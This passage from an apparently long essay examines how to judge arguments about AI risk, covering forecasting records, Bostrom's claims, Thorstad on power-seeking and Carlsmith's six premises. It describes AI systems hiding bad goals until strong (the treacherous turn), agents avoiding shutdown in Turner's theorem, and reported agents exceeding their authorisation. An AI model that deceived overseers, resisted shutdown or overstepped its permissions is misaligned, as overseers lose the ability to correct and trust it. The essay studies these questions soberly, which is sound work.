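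Bostrom has questioned predictions based on extending trends, so it is also unfair to describe him as someone who believes that trends go on for ever. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a technological "singularity" around 2045 by extending the exponential growth of computing and similar fields. Bostrom objects that the trends may not continue, and that Kurzweil had picked out the fastest-moving technologies. The world economy, which reflects all technologies, was doubling only about every twenty years.

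### Models that are too simple or too complicated

Scientists often build a model when they can't run an experiment. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would need to contain to help settle whether AI might cause human extinction. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to extinction, and they take no position on whether this is true. They name the hypothesis after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

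They explain their approach with a story about a rocket. Alice has aimed her rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model could be wrong about many things and still help Alice and Bob settle this, but not if the Moon in the model doesn't move.

Kovarik and colleagues then do the same for a common argument about AI. The argument is that people will never specify their values perfectly, that an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take its surroundings apart for resources, that humans need those surroundings to live, and that a sufficiently powerful agent will find ways around any restrictions people place on it.

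The difficulty of defining harm is part of this argument, so a model that could test it can't give the agent two buttons marked "help" and "harm". It must be possible to dismantle nearly everything in the model, and something in it must represent human extinction. The agent needs at least one way round its restrictions, such as copying itself or persuading other agents to act for it. The designers must also have made some attempt to match reality. For a rigorous result, a team of outstanding experts must be able to find a strategy in the model and prove that it is nearly optimal.

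Experts can solve some forms of poker and simple toy problems, but those leave out most of what the argument is about. The real world includes everything the argument needs, but nobody can solve it. Each requirement makes a model more complicated, so one that meets them all might be too complicated to analyse. The hypothesis can't be tested directly unless one is already confident that it is false, and even indirect tests typically require building powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI may be invisible to existing scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

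They offer this as a possibility and do not prove it. Their examples show that no requirement makes another redundant, but someone might still find a clever model that meets all the requirements and is simple enough to solve. They also suggest dividing the question into smaller ones and studying each separately. Their hypothesis is about unlimited optimisation, so even a proof would not show that any real system will get that far.

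This argument should make people on both sides more careful. Critics can correctly say that no accepted model demonstrates the danger, but such a model might not exist even if the danger were real. Researchers who fear AI can't treat the lack of a model as evidence of danger either, because most things that nobody can model don't threaten human extinction.

### Forecasts that people can check

Some forecasts do have dates. Bostrom points out in a footnote that the predicted date of the singularity had been receding at about one year per year. The mathematician I. J. Good, in 1965, expected it before 2000, and the novelist Vernor Vinge, in 1993, expected it before 2023. Both dates have passed. Kurzweil, in 2005, expected it by 2045.

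Three forecasters are too few to prove much. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied a larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI*, using a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Sotala at an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Of the predictions, 95 included a timeline for AI with roughly human abilities, and the researchers assigned each of these a single representative date. They found that the experts contradicted each other considerably, and that the most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found no support for the old joke that people always predict AI will arrive just before they die.

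Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this result came from misreading a column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed. They had taken the column to show who was an expert, but it showed who had relied on "expert authority" as opposed to a model or an argument. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, this put some people, including Good and Kurzweil, in both groups.

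Armstrong then compared the groups again, using what the predictors did for a living. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, published his figures:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
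| All predictors | 36% | 22% |

The groups look quite different, although the data are sparse. The difference doesn't show that the specialists knew more, since they may have entered the field because they already believed that success was near. AI Impacts suspects that optimists are more likely to become experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. When Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but cautious survey answers get less attention than bold predictions in interviews.

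Even with the mistake corrected, the forecasts contradicted each other, so most of them had to be wrong. In a later set of case studies, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) again judged experts to be poor at predicting when AI would arrive, and found that models did better than unaided expert judgement. That is a reason to prefer forecasters who set out their reasoning, even if the reasoning is crude.

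AI might be an unusually difficult subject, so it would help to know how well people forecast other things a decade or more ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for evidence and found very little. Most of the old forecasts were too vague to score, and few came with probabilities. It was also hard to judge how difficult the questions had been, which matters because a forecaster who predicts only easy things will look good. Hardly anyone has made careful forecasts at this range in a form that could be proved wrong, so neither macrostrategists nor their critics can cite a track record to show whether such forecasting works.

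The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do better in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers up to 2100 and debated their answers. Some were specialists in particular risks, and others were "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-range questions. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

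By 2025 the outcomes of some of the tournament's short-range questions were known, and the institute checked the forecasts against them. The specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. But people who did well on the short-range questions were no more likely to hold one view about extinction than another. The results therefore give reason to doubt both groups' sense of how fast AI is moving, but they don't help in deciding between the extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

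The AI Futures Project made much bolder forecasts in *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025, and in early 2026 it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the things it could measure was very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, developments that take a year in the scenario would take about eighteen months. This is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast, although the forecasters graded themselves. The grades also cover only the least dramatic part of the scenario. Later chapters describe AI systems taking over AI research and then deceiving their makers, and a good score for 2025 is weak evidence that this will happen.

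These errors run in both directions, so forecasters cannot correct the next forecast by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years. Many early predictors expected AI much too soon, the tournament's forecasters expected some AI achievements too late, and the AI Futures Project was again somewhat early.

### Four claims from *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, long enough ago for some of its claims to be checked against evidence. The easiest to check is a minor one. Bostrom noted that programs for playing the board game Go had been improving by about one rank a year, and that if this continued they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. As Masrani would expect, the trend did not continue, but this was because progress sped up.

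A much more important claim is that one project could get so far ahead that it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world completely. Bostrom made this depend on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A lead of a few months would be enough if that takes days, but competitors would have time to catch up if it takes decades. In 2026 several companies have models of similar strength, which counts a little against the picture of a single project racing ahead unnoticed. It does not refute the claim, because the rapid jump on which the claim depends has not happened. Bostrom could have made the claim easier to test by saying how large a gap he expected between the leading projects before that jump.

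The "treacherous turn" is even harder to test. Bostrom warned that an AI with bad goals might behave well while it was weak, so that people would not change it or switch it off, and turn on them once it was strong enough to win. On this account, both safe and dangerous systems would show good behaviour, which critics reasonably find suspicious. A fraud investigator faces the same problem when the accounts look perfect, and needs a test on which honest and dishonest people would behave differently. For AI, researchers can check whether a system acts differently when it has reason to think that nobody is watching. The claim also implies that capable systems with bad goals will hide them, so each clumsy, visible piece of misbehaviour is weak evidence against its simplest version.

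The fourth claim is instrumental convergence, which holds that intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to pursue some of the same things, such as resources and staying in operation, because these are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom set no date and did not say how many agents counted as "many". But the claim is easier to test than the treacherous turn, because it concerns behaviour that people can observe well before any catastrophe. Much of the case for fearing AI depends on it.

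### Power-seeking

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that others tend to treat as one. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would actually pursue power. The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs a still stronger claim, that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower everyone if they succeeded. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

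Defenders of the strong claim often say that AI systems will have goals their makers did not intend. Thorstad agrees that they will, to some extent. For example, one program rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such examples come from very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions too well to make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale.

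Other defenders rely on mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simplified model, keeping more options open tends to be the best policy for most of the rewards an agent might have. Being switched off leaves an agent with no options, so the best policy for most rewards is to avoid it. The researchers define "most" by shuffling the values an agent gives to different outcomes in every possible way and counting how many of the resulting agents would avoid being switched off.

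Thorstad replies that this theorem is about agents staying switched on, which falls well short of showing that they would try to conquer humanity. He also describes a "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers many options, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. If they would, people have an easy way to make them safe. If agents are intelligent enough to avoid Dreamland, then counting their options is not a reliable way to predict what they would do.

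Thorstad's best objection is to the theorem's shuffling of values. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at minus 100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but this does not show that he might easily have been one, because he did not acquire his values at random growing up. AI systems do not acquire theirs at random in training either. The theorem therefore does not settle the most important question, which is what values training actually produces. People have to answer that by studying real systems.

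Thorstad's evidence on this point is thin. He asked GPT-4o, already an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. He tried one other case, with a similar result. These answers show that the model can recognise an atrocity when somebody describes one, but they are little evidence of what a system will do over many hours of work on its own, when no one has pointed out which step would be wrong. During 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported a series of cases in which AI agents exceeded their authorisation. Some of these cases affected real organisations.

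Those cases are evidence against the hope that a system that understands its instructions will follow them. They fit Bostrom's claim that agents with ordinary goals will sometimes seek access and resources that nobody meant them to have. They do not establish the strongest of Thorstad's three claims. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task cares too little about the rule, but it might still stop well short of seeking permanent control over humanity. Thorstad argues that nobody has established the strong claim, not that it is false. More evidence could strengthen or weaken the case for it, particularly if researchers recorded how far agents go when going further would help them, and how this changes as agents become more capable.

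### Keeping score fairly

The record is mixed enough that people can easily pick the parts that suit their case. Daniel and Masrani both cited Ehrlich's failed forecast of famine, Daniel to show that short-range planning also has a poor record, and Masrani to show what happens when people mistake a trend for a law. Admirers of *Superintelligence* can cite the misbehaving agents of 2026 and leave out Go. Critics can cite sixty years of missed dates for human-level AI and leave out the forecasters in 2022 who thought a mathematics medal was many years away.

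Vague claims are even harder to test, because someone has to decide what they meant. Armstrong and Sotala recommend turning each one into the most reasonable version that evidence could support or refute. They warn against interpreting an opponent's claim as broadly as possible and one's own as narrowly as possible, a trick that Schopenhauer described. For example, a critic can read instrumental convergence as saying that every intelligent machine will try to seize power, which any well-behaved chatbot refutes. A defender can read it as saying that some machine will sometimes take more access than it needs, which any such incident confirms. Bostrom's own wording falls between these two readings.

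Authors could help by writing down in advance what would count against their claims, and scorers by going through every claim in a text instead of only the memorable ones. Claims too vague to score should stay in the total. Suppose a book makes forty predictions, of which ten come true, five fail and twenty-five are impossible to judge. Its author can truthfully say that two-thirds of the checkable predictions were right, but a government deciding whether to rely on the book should also know that only a quarter of all its predictions are known to have come true.

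## Long chains of reasoning

Most macrostrategy papers rest on more than one conjecture. The case for preparing against a black ball, for example, needs seven premises, and a reader can find each of them plausible and still be wrong to accept the conclusion. Conjunction weakens long arguments because every step has to be true, so each added step makes the predicted outcome less likely. Long arguments are also open to reversal. Even if every step is true, a point that nobody has considered yet may lead to the opposite advice, which leaves people unsure whether their efforts are helping or doing harm.

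### Steps that must all hold

If an argument has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of being true regardless of the others, the chance that all ten are true is about 11% (0.8^10). If each step has a 95% chance, the result is about 60%. A reader who finds each step plausible can easily overestimate the chance that all of them are true.

One example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. According to Holden Karnofsky's 2014 post *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Hanson lists ten propositions that together lead to signing up, and gives each a probability of 50% to 80%. If each figure is conditional on the earlier steps, the chance of success is between about 0.1% and 11%. That might be enough for someone who badly wants a second life. But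 if one of the ten actually has a probability of one in 100,000, the chance is at best about one in 750,000. It would be similarly small if Hanson has overlooked a condition that is equally unlikely to hold.

Errors in the probabilities assigned to each step do not cancel out. Raising one step from 80% to 100% increases the final probability by only a quarter, while lowering one step can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. An author who is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each step can therefore overestimate the final probability by much more than they can underestimate it.

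### Considerations that reverse the verdict

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) describes a hiker who is calculating how much water to pour out to walk faster, and then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The calculation may have been correct, but it no longer matters, because the hiker may be going the wrong way.

The loose magnet is a crucial consideration, like the point about safety that reversed the argument of "Astronomical Waste". A deliberation ladder is a series of such considerations about one goal, pointing in opposite directions in turn. Bostrom climbs one on the question of whether to fund nanotechnology, partly following Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*:

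1. Fund it, because it could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it, because armies and terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first.
4. Don't add funding, because the responsible people are already ahead. More money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare for the dangers.
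5. Push for a huge project immediately, because nobody will prepare seriously until one is under way. A project that starts early starts from a lower base and takes longer, which gives people more time to prepare.
6. Oppose extra funding, because superintelligence or worldwide surveillance could remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, while nanotechnology would not remove theirs. People will have to face all these dangers eventually, so only the order is open to choice.
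7. Don't oppose it, because a small group of opponents would change little and would make enemies among scientists. Make friends with the nanotechnologists instead, and persuade them to add safeguards.

Bostrom sees no clear reason to think the chain of reasoning ends there. A careful person who stopped at the fifth step would have campaigned for a crash programme that an equally careful person who went one step further would have tried to prevent.

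Some of these steps are easier to investigate than the list suggests. Evidence about laboratories and budgets could show whether responsible researchers are ahead. Historians could study whether governments usually prepare for a technology only after a large project has begun. The claims that someone will build nanotechnology anyway, and that only the order of the dangers is open to choice, both depend on the technological completion conjecture, and neither would follow if a ban could last.

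The last rung isn't quite a reversal either, because it changes the question from whether nanotechnology should advance more slowly to whether a small group should publicly argue that it should. Someone could want slower progress and still stay on good terms with the scientists. Later in the talk, Bostrom tentatively says that slower progress looks better.

Suppose there are n undiscovered considerations, each of which independently has a probability p of reversing the present verdict. A second reversal undoes the first, so the present verdict is right if the number of reversals is even, which has a probability of (1 + (1 − 2p)^n)/2. With three considerations and a 20% chance of reversal for each, there is a 51.2% chance of no reversals and a 9.6% chance of exactly two, so the present verdict has about a 61% chance of being right. With ten such considerations, the chance is barely above 50%.

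Here the probability that the verdict is right falls only towards 50%, rather than towards zero as it can in a conjunctive argument. The value of acting on the verdict still shrinks quickly. If a project would do as much good when the verdict is right as harm when it is wrong, then at a 61% chance of being right its expected value is only about a fifth of what it would be if the verdict were certain.

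The formula assumes that there are only two options, that the considerations are independent and equally likely to reverse the verdict, and that taking all of them into account would give the right answer. It also assumes that we know n, the number of undiscovered considerations, which nobody can count. The assumption of equal probabilities greatly affects the result. If the first undiscovered consideration has a 20% chance of reversing the verdict, and each later one has half the chance of the one before, then the present verdict has at least a 69% chance of being right, however many there are.

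So it matters whether the most important considerations tend to turn up early. They probably do in ordinary life, since, as Bostrom points out, billions of people have tried to have healthy families and successful careers and have seen what works. But most of what a utilitarian cares about lies in a distant future that nobody has experienced. Bostrom adds that it is hard even to say what utilitarianism recommends if the universe might be infinite, and that researchers may have only recently found the tools for discovering crucial considerations.

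Even minor actions can be subject to reversal. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that people no longer have to type in every address. If the main effect is to bring advanced AI slightly sooner, the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation. Few people would accept that as a reason to abolish the mailing list. The difficulty arises for anyone who judges an action by its very long-run effects, including people who work with data, because better data on how much time the list saves would not answer the worry. Bostrom suggests remedies for people in that position, such as avoiding irrevocable steps.

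### The chance that the argument is wrong

An argument can also fail through a mistake that its author never listed as a step. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put their warning about mistakes in expert reports into a formula. If X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the report's argument, the report gives only P(X|A), the probability of X given A. A reader wants P(X), and the two are related as follows:

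P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

In their example, the report's estimate of the danger is one in a billion, and the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw are each one in a thousand. Multiplying those two chances gives one in a million, so the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the best journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues look for mistakes in three places. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because no one yet knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave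 something out, as it did in the Castle Bravo test. The calculation may contain an error, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

Long arguments have more steps where such mistakes can occur. One safety analysis of an American particle accelerator examined the risk from "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The analysis took about 30 steps and estimated the risk at less than two in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

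The formula is a weighted average of the probability the argument implies and the probability one would assign if the argument were flawed. As Ord and colleagues note, it therefore raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. The lowering of high estimates matters in their own field, where researchers often issue warnings. Suppose a researcher's argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, but there is a one in five chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe would be 10%. The overall probability is about 81%. To stay near 99%, the researcher would have to be almost sure that the argument is sound, or almost sure of catastrophe even if it isn't.

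A small chance of error hardly affects a moderate probability estimate, and might change 10% to 10.001%. A substantial chance of error does matter, and arguments about the distant future rarely deserve as much trust as people give to particle physics.

P(X|not A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is flawed, is the hardest number to estimate. Many flaws are harmless, so finding one in a report doesn't tell a reader how likely the disaster is. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and their formula doesn't provide one. Anyone who applies the formula to macrostrategy will have the same trouble, and may simply choose a value that reflects their prior opinion about the conclusion. But the formula requires them to state that opinion separately, so others can see how much of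 the final figure comes from the argument.

### One chain or several perspectives

As a remedy, Karnofsky proposes choosing between actions by cluster thinking, which limits the weight of uncertain perspectives, rather than by a single chain of best guesses. To show the difference, Karnofsky compares two imaginary charities. One vaccinates children against rotavirus, and the other does basic research to improve the odds that humanity will eventually colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, counting colonisation as some very large number of lives, and then reduces each estimate to account for doubts. The vaccine estimate falls by half because the evidence may be overstated, and by half again because the organisation may be less competent than it looks. The space estimate falls by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the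 organisation, by 80% because experts seem to prefer the vaccines, and by another 95% because such charities have a worse track record.

The deductions leave a quarter of the vaccine estimate and one part in 8,000 of the space estimate. The space charity therefore still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's. An estimate that counts everyone who might one day live on other planets will easily be that large, so the deductions look severe but don't change the ranking.

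A cluster thinker uses the same facts and chooses the vaccines. The space calculation counts only slightly in favour of the space charity because it is so uncertain. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisations and their track records are better established, and all favour the vaccines. A cluster thinker gives an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty no more weight than if the claimed figure were ten times.

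Karnofsky's best argument for the limit concerns people who know that their judgement is impaired. A drunk man might think of an apparently good reason to jump from a height. He could try to discount it for his drunkenness, but he would be drunk when he decided how much to discount it. He would be safer with a rule that no argument he thinks of that evening can outweigh the ordinary reasons against jumping. Sober researchers are less impaired, but they also have to decide how much to discount their own arguments. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasters usually combine several models and don't let an extreme one dominate.

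Cluster thinking would also make the advice from the nanotechnology ladder change less often, though it wouldn't guarantee the right answer. Someone who follows the ladder lets each new point replace the previous verdict. A cluster thinker weighs all seven points together, so a new point changes the decision only if it outweighs the balance of the others.

The limit also has drawbacks. Karnofsky concedes that it can produce odd results, such as giving "this charity seems better run" the same weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". The perspectives may also overlap. Expert opinion, track records and a preference for what seems normal all tend to favour familiar activities, so three points in favour of the vaccines might be one point counted three times. A new danger, moreover, has no track record. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the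 day, dismissed getting power from atoms as moonshine. Szilard thought of the chain reaction soon afterwards, and he would have been foolish to drop it out of respect for expert opinion.

Karnofsky deals with such cases by using cluster thinking to choose between actions and sequence thinking to find and discuss ideas. He considers sequence thinking better for the second purpose because it makes assumptions visible and lets people follow an argument to a strange conclusion, and he suspects that the world as a whole needs more of it. Further work can also justify giving an argument more weight. He recalls that he at first dismissed some views about global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, but later decided that people had investigated them more thoroughly than he had realised.

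This division of labour is sensible. Under it, a paper like "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" can be good even if no government should act on it alone, and macrostrategists have a reason to look for other kinds of support before they write a policy summary.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Defenders of long arguments reply that critics can misuse multiplication too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned about AI, calls this misuse the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone divides an outcome into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely. This method can make almost anything look unlikely, including events that later occur.

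Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver wrote that Donald Trump would have to pass six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's figures, he had at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, which he won.

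According to Arbital's account, a low figure may have been reasonable in August. The more likely mistake was keeping the later stages at 50%, because a candidate who has passed four obstacles is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. Each stage's probability should assume that all the earlier stages have happened, and people find it hard to imagine being that surprised.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a disaster requires three failures, and the institutions in charge are equally likely to be careless or careful. Careless institutions have a 90% chance of each failure, and careful ones have a 30% chance. Beforehand, each failure looks 60% likely, and multiplying these figures gives about 22%. The correct answer is about 38%, because careless institutions tend to fail every time. After two failures, the institutions are probably careless, and the chance of the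 third failure is 84%, up from 60%.

The size of the error depends on how closely the steps are connected. Ten steps that are each 80% likely have an 11% chance of all being true if they are independent, but an 80% chance if they are always either all true or all false.

People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so each added stage lowers the overall probability, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more. An event may not need every stage, either. Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth.

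Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, disagrees. Yudkowsky had described Kaufman's staged estimate of whether cryonics would work as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, that he saw no important alternative routes, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He had also decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He admits that his first attempt included so many categories of "other" problems that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure, an error he later corrected.

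Kaufman is right that the multiplication is valid. For any events A, B and C, the chance that all three happen is the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both. He gives the sales funnel as an example of the method working well. Businesses estimate what share of people will get through each step toward a purchase and multiply the shares, which he says does much better than guessing the final figure directly. But businesses can measure how many people get through each step, whereas macrostrategists usually have to guess the probability of every step.

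The EA Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that listing alternative routes to an outcome can make it seem too likely, the reverse of the error Yudkowsky criticised. If someone lists ten independent ways for civilisation to collapse and gives each a 10% chance, the total chance of collapse is about 65%. An author who wants a high estimate can keep adding routes, just as a sceptic who wants a low one can keep adding stages.

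Separate arguments for one conclusion are more useful than a long chain, provided that each can stand alone. If three independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound and a conclusion needs all three, it has about a 73% chance of support. If any one of them is enough, the chance rises to 99.9%. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for offering separate arguments of this kind. Several physical theories imply that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. If the black holes didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, so those that cosmic rays have always been making would already have caused visible damage. If that were wrong too, any black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Macrostrategists could strengthen their papers in the same way, but three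 papers that all assume the completion conjecture would not provide three separate arguments.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, wrote out every premise of an argument about AI and assigned a probability to each. The argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans with a reasonable grasp of what power would let them do.

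Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and gave his own rough figures. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems will be possible and affordable. | 65% | 85% |
| People will have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 100% |
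| Making systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than making ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems will seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage. | 65% | 95% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 95% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 100% |
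| All six | About 5% | About 69% |

Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on his number. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used optimistic and pessimistic guesses for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Even so, critics can say exactly where they disagree because the premises are separate. For example, Thorstad argues that intelligent systems rarely seek power on such a scale. A reader who agrees might cut the chance that the damage grows into a permanent loss of power from 40% to 10%, which would reduce the total to a little over 1%.

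Soares objects that splitting the argument into many steps lowered Carlsmith's estimate. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%, which yields about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, so Soares suspects it mostly reflects a habit of giving moderate answers.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-premise version, assigning the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. If he had assigned 50% to every premise in both versions, the shorter one would have given a probability eight times higher than the longer one. But the agreement between his two results is only weak evidence in his favour, because he deliberately made the versions consistent.

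The number of steps also affected Soares's estimate, which was 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the drop as a sign that he had committed the fallacy a little himself. Those eight percentage points are small beside the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. In the three-premise version, that gap comes mostly from disagreement about how hard it will be to make such systems safe and whether a failure would spread until people could no longer recover. Soares gives 95% on each question, while Carlsmith gives 35% and 20%.

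Part of the second disagreement is about how people respond to early accidents. Soares describes the coronavirus pandemic as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks, and expects governments to waste it and keep permitting dangerous research on viruses. Carlsmith replies that much smaller disasters, at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, changed how countries treated nuclear power. The steps are also most clearly connected here, because if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably ignored some earlier warnings, which makes it more likely that they will fail to stop what comes next. Carlsmith says in his replies that he has been thinking about revising his estimate to reflect this kind of link.

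By 2026 companies were selling AI agents that plan and act for hours, so the premise about incentives is easier to accept than it was in 2021. A reader who accepts that such systems will be possible and that people will want to build them, but keeps Carlsmith's other four figures, gets about 10%. As with Trump after the fourth stage, those four figures may also need to change. They could rise, because the people who predicted the early steps may understand the subject better than their critics, or fall, if working with real agents shows that developers can correct them.

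Carlsmith agrees that catastrophe could happen without all six premises, for instance if someone builds the systems out of curiosity. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for other forms of power-seeking. Soares thinks the more important omission concerns the conditions for survival. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the conditions for catastrophe, so humanity survives if any one of them fails, but one could equally multiply the probabilities of the conditions for survival. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community, with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, its chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares does not endorse these figures and uses them only to show how such an argument feels.

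Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. For example, a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem. In his view, arguments differ in how many separate things they require. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you does require several unlikely things, so it is right to judge it by dividing it into steps. Considering how many separate things an argument requires is a better rule than always or never multiplying probabilities, although counting them takes judgement.

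Model error affects the two estimates very differently. Suppose there is an even chance that this whole way of thinking about AI is mistaken, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it is. Carlsmith's 5% then becomes 3.5%, and Soares's 77% becomes about 40%. Soares could reject the 2%, but he would need another argument for a higher figure. Carlsmith mentions two reasons for doubt of this kind, that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both in his probabilities but does not say how much he adjusted them.

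Neither man's estimate is enough to decide what anyone should do, and Carlsmith says that he is not comparing ways of reducing the risk. Reversal becomes a problem when someone compares them. A technique that made AI systems easier to control would lower the risk from each one, but it would also give companies a reason to use more of them, in more important jobs, perhaps before the technique was reliable. Whether someone put the danger at 5% or 77%, they would need to know which effect was larger before paying for the research.

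## Small probabilities multiplied by very large stakes

Defenders of macrostrategy can argue that people should act even if imagined cases are weak evidence, conjectures are untestable, and long arguments usually fail. If the future could hold vastly more people than the present, they can say, even a 1% chance that the argument for protecting it is right would be enough reason to act. If this argument works, critics could be right about all of the evidence without changing what anyone ought to do.

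### The argument from stakes

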